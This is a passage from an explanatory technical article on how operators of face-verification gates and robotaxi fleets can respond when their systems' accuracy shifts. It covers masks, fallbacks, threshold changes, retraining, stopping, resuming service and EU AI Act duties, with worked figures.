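If a phone fails to recognise its masked owner, the owner can enter a passcode they have already set. A gate can fall back on fingerprints only if travellers supplied them earlier, so the operator has to arrange this before people's appearance changes. The backup should also fail for different reasons than face recognition does. Masks impaired the iris system too in the 2020 DHS trial, so iris recognition may be a poor substitute. Travellers in a pandemic may not want to touch a shared fingerprint reader.

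An alternative can also weaken security. An impostor who gets three guesses at a four-digit code has a 3 in 10,000 chance of success, 30 times the chance of getting through a gate with a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 100,000. Offering the code only to masked travellers doesn't prevent this, because an impostor can put on a mask.

### Send cases to people

Officers can handle almost any change in appearance, including ones nobody planned for, but an airport can't add officers quickly. With 10,000 attempts a day and two minutes per manual check, an FNMR of 0.3% produces 30 false rejections, which take officers one hour to check. If the FNMR rises to 40%, there are 4,000 false rejections, which take 133 hours, the work of 17 officers on eight-hour shifts.

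Waiting times grow long before the desk runs out of capacity. Suppose the gate handles 1,000 genuine travellers an hour and one officer can check 30. If rejected travellers arrive at random, the average wait before a check is

wait = 2 minutes × load ÷ (2 × (1 − load)),

where load is the share of the officer's time that the checks take up.

| FNMR | Officer's load | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 10% | 7 seconds |
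| 1.5% | 50% | 1 minute |
| 2.4% | 80% | 4 minutes |
| 2.85% | 95% | 19 minutes |
| 5% | 167% | The queue grows by 20 people an hour |

An increase in the FNMR from 2.4% to 2.85% makes the wait almost five times as long. An airport that staffs its desk for the normal rate plus a small margin will therefore have little warning before the queue becomes unmanageable.

The faster responses can shrink the queue. If lowering the mask works for 70% of the 4,000 rejected travellers, 1,200 remain. If half of those can be checked against fingerprints on file, 600 still need an officer, and the checks take 20 hours instead of 133. Officers could also see the travellers with the earliest flights first. Shortening each check would raise capacity too, but tired, hurried officers will probably miss more impostors.

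Waymo's robotaxis ran into this problem during the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, which affected 130,000 customers at one point. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. The cars sent requests for confirmation at dark traffic lights, which created a backlog. Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution early in its deployment, and later acknowledged that it needed to adapt them to its current scale.

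A system that copes with small outages can fail in a large one. Waymo's account gives no figures for requests, staff or waiting times, so this example uses invented ones. If five reviewers each need 30 seconds per request, they can answer five simultaneous requests in 30 seconds. With 100 simultaneous requests, the last car waits ten minutes for an answer, blocking the cars behind it.

Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests, saying it was giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This scales better than hiring reviewers, but it removes part of a safety check, so the cars' own decisions have to be good enough. Waymo does not say that all of the 7,000 or so crossings at dark lights that day were safe. Even if they were, the true rate of unsafe crossings could be as high as about 1 in 2,300, at 95% confidence.

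### Change the threshold

Lowering the match threshold reduces false rejections but also admits more impostors. It is a tempting response because an operator can do it in minutes without new software. The table gives an invented example in which all scores follow bell curves of equal width. Thresholds are in standard deviations above the average score for pairs of bare-faced strangers.

| Photos that show a mask | Threshold | FNMR | Approximate FMR |
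|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4.27 | 0.3% | 1 in 100,000 |
| New photo only | 4.27 | 5% | 1 in 100,000 |
| New photo only | 3.58 | 1% | 1 in 6,000 |
| Both | 4.27 | 3% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Both | 3.58 | 0.5% | 1 in 120 |
| Both | 5.44 | 24% | 1 in 100,000 |

Lowering the threshold to 3.58 cuts false rejections of masked travellers from 5% to 1%, but the gate then admits about 17 times as many impostors. When the reference photo also shows a mask, the same threshold admits one impostor in 120. Raising the threshold to 5.44 for everyone would fix that, but would increase false rejections of bare-faced travellers from 0.3% to nearly 6%.

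The operator needs a separate threshold for each of the three combinations, and a mask detector to select the right one. A mask on the new photo alone usually lowers the FMR by less than half, so the operator can lower the threshold slightly for those pairs without exceeding the original FMR. In the example, this would cut the FNMR from 5% to 3.6% at best. If the operator lowered the threshold further, the FMR for those pairs would rise above its original level, and impostors could improve their chances by wearing a mask.

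A model that can decline inputs can also respond to an alarm by switching to a stricter confidence threshold. Saeed and colleagues tested this with two language models, in 50 simulated streams per dataset. On exam questions, more than 10% of the smaller model's answers after the shift were wrong in 44% of streams with the switch and 98% without it. For the larger model, the figures were 84% and 100%. The systems with and without the switch also used different confidence scores, so the switch may not explain the whole difference. On customer requests, half of which fitted none of the listed topics, the smaller model did worse with the switch. It answered 5% of requests instead of 14%, but those answers were no more reliable, and the share of streams with more than 10% wrong answers rose from 20% to 38%.

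### Send masked faces to a model built for them

Ngan and colleagues outline a design that handles masked and bare faces in one system.

1. Run a mask detector on each photo.
2. If the face is bare, extract one template from the full face and another from the region around the eyes.
3. If the face is masked, extract only the eye-region template.
4. Compare full-face templates when both faces are bare, and eye-region templates otherwise.

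When a masked traveller presents an ordinary passport, the system compares only the eye region in both photos, so identical masks should not raise the similarity score of two strangers. This could solve the worst problem in the threshold table. NIST gives the design only as an example and did not test it. The algorithms idemia-006 and pensees-001, whose FMR stayed roughly constant for every combination of masks, may work similarly, but NIST does not examine how algorithms work internally.

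Each bare-faced reference photo needs two templates, one for the full face and one for the eye region. An operator who kept only full-face templates must go back to the original photos to make the eye-region ones. Eye-region scores also need their own threshold, which the operator can set by comparing photos of different people.

The mask detector can make a few errors without raising the false non-match rate (FNMR) much. Suppose full-face comparison wrongly rejects 0.3% of bare-faced travellers and 30% of masked ones, and eye-region comparison, used when the detector flags a mask, wrongly rejects 5% of both. If the detector misses 2% of masks and wrongly flags 1% of bare faces, the FNMR is 5.5% for masked travellers and 0.35% for bare-faced ones, compared with 5% and 0.3% if the detector made no errors.

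The design helps only with changes that leave the eyes visible, so it would fail on people wearing goggles or dark glasses. An operator can use it quickly only if the vendor has already built it, and few vendors had in early 2020.

### Retrain the model

Retraining can restore much of the lost accuracy, but it is slow. A developer has to collect photos of masked people whose identities are known, train on them and then test the new version on both masked and bare faces. Idemia submitted a much-improved algorithm to NIST in July 2020, about three months after half of Americans had started wearing masks.

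Automatic adaptation is meant to shorten the response by updating the model while it runs. When correct answers aren't available, a common approach is to train the model on its own confident answers as if they were correct. This can help after a mild shift, when most of those answers are right. But if a gate confidently rejects 300 of 1,000 genuine masked travellers and then trains on its decisions, it learns that those 300 travellers don't match their own stored photos. It will reject similar travellers with even more confidence, so a monitor that relies on confidence may wrongly indicate that the model has recovered. If the gate also adds each accepted photo to the traveller's stored references, an impostor who is accepted once may be accepted on every later attempt.

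When a model retrains on its own answers, using only the most confident ones is a weak safeguard against learning mistakes. Saeed and colleagues tested a small language model on customers' banking questions and financial news, neither of which it had trained on. Even among the 5% of answers it was most confident about, 30–60% were wrong. They did not train the model on those answers, but doing so would have taught it many mistakes.

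One method updates the model only when correct answers are available. It trains the model on 300 labelled examples from the new conditions, mixed with stored examples from earlier ones, and compares the old and new versions on 80 other examples. It keeps the update only if the new version is better by a statistical test and loses no more than 5 percentage points of accuracy on earlier conditions. Otherwise it restores the old version.

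The test counts the examples on which only one version is right. Suppose the update corrects 12 answers and gets 5 wrong that were right before. A fair coin flipped 17 times would land heads at least 12 times with a probability of 7%, which is below the 10% limit, so the update passes. If the update corrects only 10 and gets 5 newly wrong, the probability is 15% and the update fails, even though it raised accuracy by 6 percentage points.

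With the smaller of two language models, the method accepted every useful update in three runs and rejected every update in a control stage where nothing had changed. Average accuracy ended at 70.5%, against 66.3–68.1% for five standard methods. With the larger model, the method rejected gains of 2.5–7.5 points because 80 examples were too few to confirm them, and its final accuracy was 0.4–1.4 points lower than that of the other methods. Most of the benefit came from the training itself. Leaving out the stored examples lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 4.8 points, while accepting every update lowered it by only 1.2. The acceptance test is therefore more useful for blocking useless updates than for raising accuracy.

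A gate would need stricter settings. At an error rate of 5%, 80 masked travellers produce only about four errors, and an update would have to fix all four without adding any. A permitted loss of 5 percentage points on earlier conditions is also far too large, since it would let the error rate on bare faces rise from 0.3% to 5.3%.

The operator must set the confidence threshold again after any update. Saeed and colleagues did this with 160 examples per dataset, which is too few for a reliable threshold. They aimed for at most 10% wrong answers, but the updated smaller model got 11.6% of its answers wrong on its original tasks. On financial news, it answered about 5 of 400 questions and got 2 of them wrong.

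### Stop

Switching a system off takes seconds, but at an airport gate it requires more staff than any other response. If 1,000 travellers arrive each hour and a manual check takes two minutes, the airport needs 34 officers at the desk. A gate that wrongly rejects 40% of genuine travellers still lets 600 an hour through, so closing it because of false rejections makes the queue longer.

False matches are a stronger reason to stop, because the airport can't easily find an impostor who has already passed. But a partial stop may be enough. If the FMR has risen only when both photos show masks, the operator can stop accepting masked reference photos and keep the gate open for everyone else.

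Vehicles need a planned way to stop. When Waymo paused its service, it told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves so that they would not add to the congestion or get in the way of emergency vehicles. According to the commentary at Stanford CIS, whoever directs the fleet also needs to see which cars are blocking others, because some may have to move first.

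### Resume normal service

The end of an alarm is not enough reason to resume, because some monitors go quiet once masks are common in their reference data too. These rules are safer:

- **Measure accuracy in the new conditions.** If the gate tolerates an FNMR of 1%, 300 checked genuine attempts without an error are enough to show at 95% confidence that it meets the limit. But a healthy gate with a rate of 0.3% would fail that test 59% of the time. With 775 attempts and at most three errors allowed, it would pass about 79% of the time. The checks take about 26 hours of staff time, and the operator should fix the number in advance instead of stopping when the result looks good.
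- **Check false matches separately** for each combination of masked and bare photos, especially after a threshold change.
- **Set a lower limit for resuming than for the alarm.** If the alarm goes off at 1% and service resumes at 0.9%, chance alone may switch the gate on and off repeatedly. Resuming at 0.5% avoids most of this, although confirming the lower rate takes more checks.
- **Reopen in stages**, starting with one gate in ten while the desk still has its extra staff.
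- **Give every temporary measure an end date.** A lowered threshold is easy to forget once the queue has gone.

The return to normal can also be a sudden change. When people take their masks off, reference photos from the masked period no longer match how travellers look. The operator should replace those photos before then, or at least rehearse the change from masked to unmasked faces too.

### Who must be told

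Under the EU's AI Act, organisations that use a high-risk AI system, called deployers, must monitor it according to the provider's instructions (European Commission, *Article 26*). If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk as the Act defines it, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, they must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. An airport with these duties would therefore need a plan for running without its gates.

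These duties do not apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. The EU postponed the high-risk rules in 2026, partly because technical standards were late, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains. An operator should also check whether the system counts as high-risk, because Annex III's biometrics entry excludes systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, as a face verification gate does.

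Companies that provide high-risk systems must collect and analyse data on the systems' performance throughout their lifetime. Springlex's *Article 72* (2024) shows that some of these data may come from deployers, such as the airport, so the contract should state which logs the airport will share. The 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, requires the Commission to issue guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027.

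NIST's *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects problems from 87 papers and three workshops but does not recommend particular methods. Several of the problems apply to gates and cars, although the report focuses mainly on generative AI. Workshop participants said it was unclear what to do once a monitor finds an anomaly, and asked for thresholds that would trigger a review or a correction. They were also unsure where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to a security flaw.

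An operator can settle the first of these problems in advance by assigning an action and a named person to each alarm level. For example, with one officer at the desk, the duty supervisor might turn on the request to lower masks when the FNMR passes 1%, and open a second desk at 2%, before the wait starts to rise steeply.
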